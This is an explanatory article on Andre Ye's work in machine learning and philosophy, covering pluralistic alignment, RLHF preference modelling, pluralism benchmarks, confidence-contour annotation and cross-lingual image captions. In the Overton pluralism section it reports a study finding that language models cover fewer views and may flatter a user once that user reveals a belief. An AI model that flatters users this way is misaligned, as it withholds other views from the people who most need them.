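# Andre Ye on pluralistic alignment and the philosophy of machine learning

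## Who Andre Ye is and why he questions the single correct label

Andre Ye is a researcher in machine learning and philosophy. Much of his work concerns the common machine learning practice of recording one correct answer for each training example, even where competent people would answer differently. He did most of the work he is known for while he was an undergraduate at the University of Washington. He also wrote "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment", a 2024 conference paper, with eleven others. Alignment means making an AI system act according to human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment treats differing human values and perspectives as legitimate and represents them explicitly.

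### Education and positions

Ye entered the university straight from middle school through the Robinson Center's early entrance programme, according to Joseph (2025) in *2025 Dean's Medalists, Energized & Inspiring*. The Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Andre Ye* gives his age at enrolment as 15. Ye writes on his CV that he was admitted at 14, and both figures can be right if he had a birthday in between. From 2021 to 2025 he studied for a BA in philosophy and a BS in computer science, with minors in mathematics and history. On his home page from those years, he asked how to design AI that helps philosophers in their work and how philosophy can help people build better AI.

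Ye's interest in labels grew out of practical work. For fifteen months, until May 2022, he worked in a kidney pathology laboratory at the university's medical school on segmentation, which means marking the parts of an image that belong to a given structure. According to the Allen School (2024), the university's school of computer science, this work inspired the project he proposed to Amy X. Zhang, a professor there who runs the Social Futures Lab. The project became confidence contours, a method in which annotators (the people who label examples) draw one outline around what surely belongs to an object and another around what possibly does. Ye described the approach as "leveraging human subjectivity instead of working around it". Zhang said that neither she nor the doctoral student who helped mentor Ye had worked with medical data before, and that they learned from him.

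He then worked with Zhang and Ranjay Krishna, another professor at the school, to study how language and culture affect what people mention when they describe a picture. In a later project, he used interviews with philosophers to study whether language models can help people think.

In April 2025 Ye won a Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowship, which supports immigrants and children of immigrants in graduate study. More than 2,600 people applied for 30 places, according to the University of Washington's *UW undergraduate with interdisciplinary AI focus earns fellowship of up to $90,000* (2025). In the same article, Ye said he had grown up expecting to make a technical contribution and had not seen philosophy, history or literature as "places where I was poised to contribute". According to the University of Washington's *Andre Ye*, he aims for a faculty post that joins philosophy and computer science.

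The university announced in April 2025 that Ye would begin a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that autumn, and Joseph repeated the plan in June. The Soros profile lists the MIT degree but also puts it in the future tense. He has probably enrolled, but none of these sources confirms it, and the news log on his own website stops in June 2024.

### The books and the blog

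Ye was teaching machine learning in print before he published research on it. In spring 2020, the publisher Apress approached him about a book on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The 451-page *Modern Deep Learning Design and Applications* came out in November 2021. The 858-page *Modern Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (Ye and Wang, 2022) followed. (Ye calls his co-author Andy Wang; some booksellers list him as Zian Wang.) Ye also wrote a blog on the publishing site Medium, though he now describes the blog as no longer active. Magda Balazinska, the director of the Allen School, told Joseph that it held over 350 essays and had drawn more than 10 million views.

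In his first book, *Modern Deep Learning Design and Applications*, Ye complains that most teaching materials are "code-centric", meaning that they explain each concept through the program that implements it. He compares the resulting understanding to a high-variance curve, which passes through every known data point but goes wrong in the gaps between them. On this view, a student who knows deep learning only as a set of programs can handle familiar programs but gets stuck on a new problem. Ye's remedy is to teach intuitive theory first. The comparison is a good one, but he offers no evidence that students taught his way do better. The book opens with nearly fifty pages on Keras, a software library, so his disagreement with code-centred teaching is one of emphasis.

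In *Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, a longer essay revised from the introduction to the second book, Ye questions how broadly tree-based methods outperform neural networks on tabular data, the sort that fits in a spreadsheet. (A tree-based method sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether an income exceeds some figure.) Practitioners generally held that trees did better. Ye does not dispute the test results, but he points out that the studies relied on a small family of familiar datasets, on subjects such as Californian house prices and wine quality. Biological measurements, video recommendations and listings that mix photographs with numbers are tabular data too, and engineers mostly use neural networks for them. He fully accepts that trees do better in small and simple cases. One of his supporting claims is too strong. He writes that, to his knowledge, tree models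 cannot handle mixed data effectively, yet an engineer can turn a photograph into a list of numbers and give the list to a tree model. The engineer would normally use a neural network for that first step, however, so the objection does little to weaken Ye's argument.

Ye also argues in this essay that interpretability is "more an attribute of the human observer than the model itself", a remark that bears more directly on his later work. He is answering critics who say that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees. He points out, correctly, that nobody can really read a large ensemble of trees working on hundreds of features, even though each split is easy to understand. But almost any observer can follow a tree with four splits but not a network with a million weights, so interpretability must also depend on the model.

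One Medium article reached a much larger audience and, Ye recalls in *Data Science Articles*, set off a public argument among the psychologist Steven Pinker, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, the Keras author François Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The argument seems to have been about whether neural networks can only interpolate between examples they have seen or can also extrapolate beyond them. Marcus had tested this in 1998, as he later recounted in Communications of the ACM, by training small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so none of the training examples had 1 as the last digit.

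According to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, LeCun thinks it makes no sense to accuse networks of merely interpolating, because in high dimensions everything is extrapolation. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and a new one almost never falls between the training photographs in the strict geometrical sense. Both men can be right, because a network may extrapolate in LeCun's sense on nearly every picture and still not have learned the rule that Marcus was testing for.

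### How many answers become one

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples, such as photographs, and annotators give each one a label, such as "cat". The model guesses each example's label, a formula measures how far the guess is from the annotators' label, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the gap. This repeats many thousands of times. The label that a dataset treats as correct is called the ground truth. In practice it is often whichever label most annotators chose, although the term suggests a fact about the world. For a label like "cat", the term is accurate enough.

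Suppose ten annotators judge a picture and six answer yes. A majority vote records only "yes". If p is the probability that the model gives to yes, the usual penalty is −log p, which falls until p reaches 1, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence even though the annotators disagreed. If the dataset keeps all ten answers, the average penalty is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model learns to reproduce the split. The model still can't distinguish two groups with firm opposing views from ten people who were all unsure.

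Chatbots go through a further stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices. It gives every answer a single score r, and in the most common version the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in scores:

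P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60 per cent of raters choose A, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. When that penalty is weak, the chatbot gives answer A nearly every time, even though 40 per cent of raters chose B. The standard score doesn't record who the raters were or why they chose as they did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2025 article listed on PhilPeople, calls the wider approach "preferentist". Among other things, this approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values.

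Whether any of this is a mistake depends partly on what values are. Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values which cannot all be reduced to one. Monists think they can. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks honesty and loyalty matter only so far as they produce happiness. A pluralist thinks the two can conflict, even within one person, with no common unit for weighing them. Pluralism differs from relativism, on which a value holds only for those who accept it, and from the fact that people disagree. If ten annotators split six to four, that does not prove pluralism, because the four may be wrong.

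### Verdictive and discursive datasets

Ye's own objection to the single label is based on how people form concepts. He set it out in 2024 as a Mary Gates Research Scholar (a university award for undergraduate research), in a project mentored by Krishna. In the Mary Gates Endowment for Students' *Andre Ye*, he writes that machine learning traditionally works with "verdictive datasets", in which each example receives one determinate label. But he considers morality, aesthetics and social norms discursive, meaning that people form and reshape these concepts by talking, both in private and across whole societies. The project was to build discursive datasets, which would record such talk about images, and to find out what vision models could do with them.

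Suppose ten annotators must say whether a photograph of a man eating lunch on a gravestone is disrespectful, and six say yes. A verdictive dataset stores the image with only the label "disrespectful".

Now suppose the annotators talk, and the dataset includes their conversation. The first objects that the man is using a grave as furniture. The second answers that her family takes food to the cemetery every spring and eats it beside the dead. A third asks whose grave it is. The first reconsiders and says he would drop his objection if the man were the widower, but keep it if he were a tourist. A fourth, who also voted yes, says nobody should sit on the stone, whoever they are.

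The majority label leaves out the four dissenters. Keeping the vote count would include them, but it wouldn't show that the six in the majority had different reasons for their answer. The first annotator's yes depends on the man's relation to the dead, and the fourth's depends on where the man is sitting. Changing one fact about the picture would change the vote, in a direction nobody could predict from "six to four".

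The discursive record also has drawbacks. It is slow and expensive to collect, and it provides no agreed answer for scoring a model right or wrong. Whoever speaks first or most confidently may sway the others, which is one reason annotators often work alone. The reasons people give may also be poor evidence, because people often judge first and look for justifications afterwards. And a website still needs a yes-or-no decision on whether to take the photograph down.

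A model trained on the label could learn to predict what most annotators would say about similar pictures. It might do so by a shortcut, such as treating food near a gravestone as a sign of disrespect, and it would then judge the second annotator's family disrespectful. A model trained on the discussion could learn which facts the judgement depends on, what each party would accept as an answer, and when to ask a question before judging. Or it could learn only to produce sentences that sound like people arguing about cemeteries. A fairly direct test is to tell the model that the man is the widower and see whether its version of the first annotator drops the objection while its version of the fourth does not.

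In his one-paragraph description, Ye does not defend his main philosophical step. He appeals to "philosophical, psychological, and sociological work" without naming any. Even if people form a concept through discussion, it may still have a definite answer in a given case. Lawyers argued for centuries over what counts as negligence, and courts still find people negligent. A defender of labels could accept Ye's whole account of where moral concepts come from and treat the discussion as a better way of reaching the verdict. Ye's stronger argument is the loss of information in the gravestone case, which does not depend on whether a right answer exists. The proposal is also untested as far as the public record shows, since his CV lists no dataset or paper from the project.

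## Three ways an AI system can be pluralistic

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) set out the main definitions of pluralistic alignment. Ye is the seventh of its twelve authors. The paper does not state who did what, so its claims belong to all twelve jointly. Taylor Sorensen, the first author, later built a doctoral dissertation on the paper, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), which lists Ye among the paper's authors and credits the group with coining the term "pluralistic alignment".

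Ye's discursive datasets would change what a model learns from, while the roadmap is about how a finished model should answer when reasonable people disagree. Its example question is whether a government may moderate what people post on social media. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a country's people oppose all such moderation as a threat to free speech, 30 per cent accept it only against terrorism, and 20 per cent also accept it against false information. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out all three positions in one reply. Under steerable pluralism, a user can tell the model to answer as a defender of free speech would, and it argues against moderation. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives one position per reply and opposes all moderation in about 500 of every thousand replies.

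These aims can conflict. A model that always sets out all three positions can't also simply answer "no" half the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not satisfy every definition.

### Overton pluralism

Political scientists use the term "Overton window" for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend it to the answers to any question. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if

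M(x) = W(x)

The model therefore fails if it leaves out a reasonable answer, and it also fails if it includes an unreasonable one.

Because of the "or" in the definition of a reasonable answer, a belief that the evidence refutes, such as that vaccines cause autism, counts as reasonable if enough people hold it. The model would then present a settled matter as an open one. Developers can impose further restrictions, for example on grounds of safety. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models do this badly. This helps if "support" means evidence, but it could make the problem worse if "support" means the number of believers.

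Someone also has to decide which views fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues propose polling a population, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the result still depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and one remedy is to measure a separate window for each group. Developers already set windows through training. Most of the models tested for *POW* (2025) would argue for left-wing liberal positions, even fairly extreme ones, but would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions or for positions that were both liberal and economically right-wing.

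In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used the public's responses to define the Overton window. They recruited 1,208 people, representative of the US population, and collected answers to 60 questions from eight language models. They identified the viewpoints on each question from participants' votes for and against statements, and the people who held each viewpoint rated how well a model's answer represented them. The basic score is the share of viewpoints whose holders feel represented by the answer. An answer that represents two of five viewpoints scores 0.4.

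The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Their pooled answers reached 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were not represented by any model. On political questions, answers that looked more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), which makes sense because a bland answer can avoid offending people without representing them. The scores reflect American views at one point in time, and whether participants felt represented may depend partly on an answer's tone.

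Developers can train a model to cover a range of viewpoints. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a model for matching as many reference viewpoints as possible, with a smaller reward for keeping its own viewpoints distinct. Their program matches each viewpoint in the answer to at most one reference viewpoint, so a vague sentence can't earn credit twice. When they removed the reward for distinctness, the model raised its coverage score by writing longer and longer answers.

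On the team's own test, a trained model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 37.4 per cent higher than GPT-OSS, a model with 20 billion. It also scored 19.1 per cent higher than Modular Pluralism, a system that combines the output of several models, each trained on a different community's texts. But on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the trained model scored 0.359 and GPT-OSS scored 0.421. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, with no special training but an instruction to give several perspectives. The training did help, since the same small model scored 0.326 with an instruction alone. The large lead on the team's own test is less impressive because a language model wrote the reference viewpoints for both the training and the test, and people only reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these viewpoints may favour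 the values of majority groups.

Telling a model to be pluralistic also did well in *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for health questions. The team measured what share of the relevant values each answer expressed in 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination. The instruction beat Modular Pluralism for all eight aligned models and six of the eight unaligned ones. With the aligned ChatGPT, answers expressed 32.2 per cent of the relevant values with the instruction and 18.1 per cent with Modular Pluralism.

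The measure exaggerates this gap because the scoring program checks answers sentence by sentence, which gives longer answers more chances to match a value. The instructed ChatGPT averaged 11.6 sentences per answer, compared with 5.2 for Modular Pluralism. Human judges who compared answers side by side were more favorable to Modular Pluralism than the automatic judge was, but they did not clearly prefer it either. Developers of a complicated pluralistic system should therefore show that it works better than adding one line to the prompt.

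All these tests use neutral questions. Mundada and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. A model could do well on a benchmark and still flatter a user who has already taken a side, even though that user may have the most to gain from hearing other views.

### Steerable pluralism

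Let A be a set of attributes, such as moral theories, cultures or single values. A model M is steerably pluralistic if, for each attribute a in A, its answer M(x, a) to a question x is consistent with a or follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues want steerable models because a model trained heavily towards one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. They accept that developers will have to rule out some attributes, such as hate speech, which again raises the question of who decides.

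Broad attributes also invite stereotyping. A utilitarian's answer to a dilemma may follow fairly directly from the theory, but Japanese people have no single answer, and a model that gives one is stereotyping them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest testing combinations of attributes, such as nationality, age and religion. This makes the groups smaller, but people within them still disagree.

A better remedy may be to steer a model by a person's values. In the dissertation, Sorensen describes value profiles, short texts that a language model infers from someone's earlier judgements. The profiles kept at least 70 per cent of the predictive information in those judgements. Grouping people by their profiles also explained their differences better than the most predictive demographic grouping.

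Ordinary training after the base stage seems to make models harder to steer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a description and a few examples, such as one person's previous survey answers, and tested how well the models predicted the next answer. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven.

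Faithfulness is hard to check from verdicts alone, since a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how much weight the European Court of Human Rights gave to each of 45 features of a case in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. They then did the same for ten models deciding the same cases. The models scored from −0.21 to 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern of weights as the court's and 0 means no relation. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-5.4-nano, rose to about 0.70 once the researchers described the court's weights to it.

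The same method gave a more awkward result on old German consumer credit decisions, in which lenders had given noticeable weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. The five models tested here relied on these attributes less than the lenders had, and describing the lenders' policy to them raised no model's score above 0.21. A perfectly steerable model would have copied the discrimination. The definition measures only whether a model follows the chosen perspective, so someone must judge separately whether it should follow that perspective.

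### Distributional pluralism

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does. Researchers who use models to try out surveys or simulate a society need this property. It is less attractive in a chatbot that gives advice, because a harmful view held by 60 per cent of people would appear in 60 per cent of replies. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but it then no longer matches the population. They also point out that a general chatbot has no obvious target population and that many open-ended questions have no known answer frequencies. For open-ended writing, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids the need for these frequencies by comparing a model's outputs with individual human responses.

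For survey questions, they measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the population's distribution of answers P, the model's Q and the average of the two R. The calculation first finds how far P lies from R:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / R(y))

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It then finds D(Q‖R) in the same way, averages the two results and takes the square root. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

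Suppose a population splits 60/40 and a model answers 70/30. R is then 65/35, the two results are 0.0078 and 0.0081, and the distance is about 0.09. If the model answers 95/5 instead, R is 77.5/22.5, the results are 0.110 and 0.171, and the distance is about 0.37. Both models favour the same answer as the population, but the 95/5 model exaggerates the majority far more.

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training causes this kind of exaggeration. A base model learns to predict text, and the usual penalty is lowest when it reproduces a split, as with the six-to-four vote among annotators. RLHF does not have this property. To test this, they compared base models with aligned ones on a 120-item personality inventory and 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys. One survey question is whether divorce is morally acceptable. They showed each model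 a few sample questions with answers, recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter, and averaged the results over five prompts with different sample answers.

In these 2024 results, the distance to Japanese people's answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the larger LLaMA2 model. The American and German results were similar. GPT-3's distance to the Japanese answers hardly changed, and its distance on the personality items fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The team advises caution with the GPT-3 comparison because they could not confirm that the aligned model was built from the base model OpenAI offered.

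The aligned models also concentrated their probability on fewer answers. To see how much this alone explained, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, so that 70/20/10 might become 10/70/20. Shuffling keeps the same concentration but removes any link to the answers people favour.

| Distance to Japanese answers | Base | Aligned | Base, shuffled | Aligned, shuffled |
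|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Gemma's distance rose by 0.18 with the real labels and by 0.16 with the shuffled ones. For LLaMA2 13B, the rise was larger with the shuffled labels. Lost spread could therefore account for nearly all of the increase in these two models. The aligned versions still did better with real labels than with shuffled ones, so they seem to have kept information about which answers are popular.

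The control also weakens the case for base models. Gemma's base version with scrambled answers (distance 0.45) came closer to Japanese opinion than the aligned version with its answers intact (0.51). A model can evidently get a fairly good distance just by spreading probability across the answers, and base Gemma spread it widely. Its average entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the probability is on one answer, was 1.4, compared with 0.96 for Japanese respondents and 0.81 for the aligned version. The aligned model's entropy was closer to the public's, but the distance measure heavily penalises a model that concentrates on the wrong answer. So the experiment supports the claim that alignment narrowed these models' answers, but it is much weaker evidence that the base models represented Japanese opinion well.

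Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, agree that repeated answers from an aligned model are more alike, but they think little of value is lost. On 434 contested yes-or-no questions, the base version of LLaMA2 7B usually took one side, while the aligned version usually presented both. Content that appeared only in the base answers tended to be unhelpful. On this reading, alignment moves the variety from many separate replies into one longer reply; the aligned replies were about eleven times as long. However, the comparison could not detect views that neither model expressed, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues' low scores suggest that there are many. A reply that presents both sides also does not help a researcher who needs to know how many people take each side.

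Newer results are encouraging for that researcher. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues found the familiar loss in three more recent model families. In 20 of 21 comparisons, the instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution than the base version. Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on tasks with many valid answers. Each training sequence usually contains a description followed by several answers from the same source in random order, and the model is penalized only on its predictions of the answers. The description doesn't determine which answer comes next, so the model does best by matching the source's distribution of answers.

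The models trained with Spectrum Tuning came closer to the target than the base models in ten comparisons, tied in ten and did worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma diverged from the target by 0.270 after ordinary instruction tuning, 0.094 as a base model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. (These divergences look smaller than the 2024 distances because those distances are square roots of divergences.) The Spectrum-tuned models were generally worse than instruction-tuned ones at tasks with a single correct answer. Developers can therefore recover the lost spread, but so far doing so has made the models less useful in general.

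### Pluralistic benchmarks

Most benchmarks give a model one score. Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds that score several goals separately. A multi-objective benchmark reports a score for each goal, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can shift between goals on request, for example by giving helpfulness 80 per cent of the weight for one user and 30 per cent for another.

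A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each member of a chosen group of people separately. Juror i gives an answer a rating jᵢ, and a welfare function combines the n ratings:

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much weight the function gives to inequality. At α = 0, the function is the ordinary average, which a utilitarian would want. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating matters, which gives the max-min rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

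Suppose three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6.3 to 5.7. The second has the higher geometric mean, 5.6 to 4.3, and it also wins under the max-min rule because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 1. The winner therefore depends on α, which can't be chosen from the jurors' ratings alone. The sum also assumes that one juror's 6 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues admit may be false.

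Many value pluralists would object to weighting values against each other at all. If honesty and loyalty have no common unit, no weighting of the two is right, and a benchmark that rewards a model for following weightings measures something that doesn't exist. Sorensen and colleagues concede that trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with this view, and that jury-pluralistic benchmarks also assume a common scale. The concession matters because Sorensen defines value pluralism this way in the dissertation. The objection doesn't apply to multi-objective benchmarks as long as nobody adds up the scores. But these benchmarks will often leave a safer model and a more helpful one tied at the top, and a developer who can release only one still has to choose.

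## Uncertainty, culture and perspective in images

Two of Ye's studies start at an earlier stage than the roadmap, with what annotators can record about an image. In the first, he and his co-authors gave annotators a way to mark their uncertainty. In the second, they compared how speakers of different languages describe the same image. In a solo essay, Ye asks whether building machines that see can make people more aware of how they see.

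### Confidence contours

A lung scan may show a small dense growth, called a nodule, with a faint protrusion on one side. An annotator who draws a single outline has to either include the protrusion or leave it out. Someone who is certain that it belongs to the nodule draws the same outline as someone who thinks this only slightly more likely than not, so the outline doesn't show how certain the annotator was. Comparing several annotators' outlines doesn't always reveal uncertainty either, because they may all hesitate and then leave the protrusion out.

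In *Confidence Contours*, Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023) ask each annotator for two outlines. The annotator first draws a "min" contour around everything that surely belongs to the nodule, then copies it with a button and enlarges the copy to include anything that possibly belongs, which gives the "max" contour. The two coincide where nothing is in doubt. According to Ye, the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at HCOMP, a conference on human computation.

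In the slides for their conference talk, Ye and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. When image quality is poor, annotators' lines scatter gradually around an edge, and averaging them works well enough. When it is unclear whether a structure belongs to the nodule, some annotators include all of it and others include none. An averaged line might then cut through the middle of the structure, where nobody thinks the boundary is. One of the closing slides replaces "ground truth" with "ground truths".

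Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and an annotator's min contour encloses 120 of them and the max contour 180. Then 120 pixels surely belong, 60 are doubtful and 820 surely don't belong. A second annotator draws one ordinary outline of 150 pixels, containing 114 of the sure pixels, 30 of the doubtful ones and 6 from outside the max contour. Compared with this outline, the min contour wrongly includes 6 pixels and the max contour wrongly excludes 6. Ye and colleagues divide each error by the area that the contour and the outline cover together, which gives 6/156, or 0.04, and 6/186, or 0.03. If the first annotator had drawn only the 120-pixel outline, it would have wrongly excluded 36 pixels, for an error of 36/156, or 0.23.

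An ordinary segmentation model can learn the contours with almost no change. It produces two maps instead of one, and the training program adds up the errors:

total loss = L(predicted min, drawn min) + L(predicted max, drawn max)

Ye and colleagues used the Dice loss, which is one minus twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. If the model predicts a min region of 110 pixels and 100 of them fall within the annotator's 120, the loss is 1 − 200/230, or 0.13. If it predicts a max region of 190 pixels and 170 fall within the annotator's 180, the loss is 1 − 340/370, or 0.08. Training reduces the sum of the two losses, which is 0.21 in this example.

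For the annotation study, they took the 400 images on which radiologists had disagreed most from a public collection of lung scans. They added 200 synthetic images, called FoggyBlob, that people can judge without medical training. Each shows a central mass with blurred branches. Thirty students annotated the lung scans and 15 annotated the synthetic images. Each student marked 40 images with contours and 40 with single outlines. The introduction calls the lung annotators medical students, but the method section describes them as undergraduates in the biological sciences. Still, these students differed from the radiologists no more than the radiologists differed from one another. The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary scans, because hard images suit the method.

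Contours took more work than single outlines. On the lung scans, the average time rose from 27 to 44 seconds, which is still less than two people would need to draw one outline each. Annotators' average rating of mental demand rose from 3.7 to 4.9 out of 10, and no workload rating rose by more than 1.3 points.

The contours contained other people's outlines better than single outlines did, with an average error 19.9 per cent lower on the lung scans and 41.8 per cent lower on the synthetic images. But an annotator could avoid all error on this measure by being vague, marking nothing as sure and the whole image as possible. More reassuringly, the doubtful area tended to be larger where other people's single outlines disagreed more (a correlation of 0.59 on the lung scans), although large nodules may inflate both quantities. Annotators also agreed more closely about what surely belonged to a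 lung nodule than about where to draw a single outline, but they agreed no more closely about what possibly belonged.

Ye and colleagues then trained 144 configurations of four common model designs, once on single outlines and once on contours. They found no significant difference in the final loss, so contours seem about as easy to learn as single outlines. But because each model was scored against its own kind of label, the experiment can't show that contours lead to more accurate diagnoses.

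The argument that contours are useful in medicine rests on half-hour interviews with five specialists, four of them doctors. They compared a single outline, a pair of contours and a continuous map, which shades each pixel by the model's uncertainty. They generally liked contours when it was unclear whether a structure belonged to the nodule, and found a single outline sufficient otherwise. Several found the continuous map hard to use because they didn't know where to draw the boundary. One doctor who had not worked with AI mistook its shading for brightness in the scan. Interviews with five people looking at examples can't establish that contours improve decisions. Ye and colleagues also concede that doctors treat lung nodules with safety margins that already cover most of the uncertainty, and they suggest the brain and abdomen as better tests.

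Two levels of confidence also leave out a lot of information. A pixel that an annotator thinks is 90 per cent likely to belong looks the same as one at 10 per cent if both lie between the contours. The contours also can't show that two doubtful structures either both belong or both don't, or that exactly one of them belongs. They do not record why the annotator hesitated. Annotators may also differ in what they count as possible, so contours from different people may not mean the same thing. A developer who wanted distributional pluralism, with each reading appearing as often as experts hold it, would still need to ask many experts.

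### Image descriptions across languages

Annotators can also differ in what they think worth mentioning. In *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) challenged the assumption that everyone sees much the same things in a picture. The study's earlier title was *Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations*, and it appeared at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition as *Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2025). The final title is the most modest of the three and fits the evidence best, since the study measured captions and could not observe perception directly.

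The human captions came from Crossmodal-3600, a collection of 3,600 images from around the world with captions in 36 languages. Ye and colleagues used the captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They also generated captions with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and with a commercial Google service. GPT-4 translated everything into English, and a second language model turned each caption into a list of objects, relations and attributes.

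Ye and colleagues combined the objects, relations and attributes from three captions at a time, either all from one language or from three different ones, and compared the sizes of the resulting lists. For example, "A small brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" contains two objects (dog and sofa), one relation (the dog sleeps on the sofa) and three attributes (small, brown and red). If a second caption mentions a dog on a couch beside a window, the program treats the couch and the sofa as the same object, so the combined list has three objects and two related pairs.

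| Average per set of three captions | Objects, one language | Objects, mixed | Relations, one language | Relations, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 2.98 | 4.35 | 1.77 | 2.94 |
| LLaVA | 4.78 | 5.93 | 3.95 | 4.54 |
| Google service | 3.48 | 4.17 | 2.77 | 3.40 |

They summarise the gains as 29.9 per cent more objects, 24.5 per cent more relations and 46.0 per cent more attributes. The figure for objects matches the average of the three rises in the table, but the rises in relations average about 35 per cent, so the summary figures are best treated as approximate.

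The extra objects mentioned in the multilingual captions were mostly real. On images from Visual Genome, a dataset with very detailed annotations, Google captions in English, French and Chinese matched 23.9 per cent more of the annotated objects than three English captions. The multilingual sets also varied more in how concrete their wording was, though only slightly more when people wrote the captions.

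Wordier captions could explain some of the gain, but they can't explain all of it. Three human captions mentioned 3.41 objects on average in Japanese and 2.59 in English, so swapping Japanese captions into an English set would raise the count even if the two groups noticed the same things. But the mix of English, French and Chinese captions mentioned 3.71 objects, about 31 per cent more than the average of those three languages on their own. Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022), in *Crossmodal-3600*, had also tried to keep the style of the captions consistent across languages, and their annotators wrote them directly instead of translating.

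Translation is a less likely explanation. Native speakers gave GPT-4's translations an average of 4.68 out of 5 and judged that 98.4 per cent of the important visual information had survived. Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess each translated caption's original language. It was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for random guessing. They take this as evidence that translation left no recognisable traces. However, the result is awkward for their own thesis, because if speakers of different languages regularly mention different things, the classifier should have been able to use those differences. Perhaps the differences depend on the image, or the classifier was too crude to find them.

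The individual annotators are a more serious problem. Berger and Ponti (2024) point out in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* that Crossmodal-3600 had only two annotators per language. A set of three Korean captions may reflect the habits of only two people, while a mixed-language set reflects those of three. The dataset also has only about two captions per image in each language, according to *Crossmodal-3600*, a guide by the software company Weights & Biases. Ye and colleagues do not explain how they assembled three captions in one language. If they sometimes used the same caption twice, the one-language lists would be too short.

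Their own small follow-up largely avoids this problem. Ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan described 30 images. Adding Japanese captions to English ones gave 8.4 per cent more objects than adding further English captions. This gain is much smaller than the main study's, which suggests that individual habits account for much of the larger figures. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up used different images and only one pair of languages.

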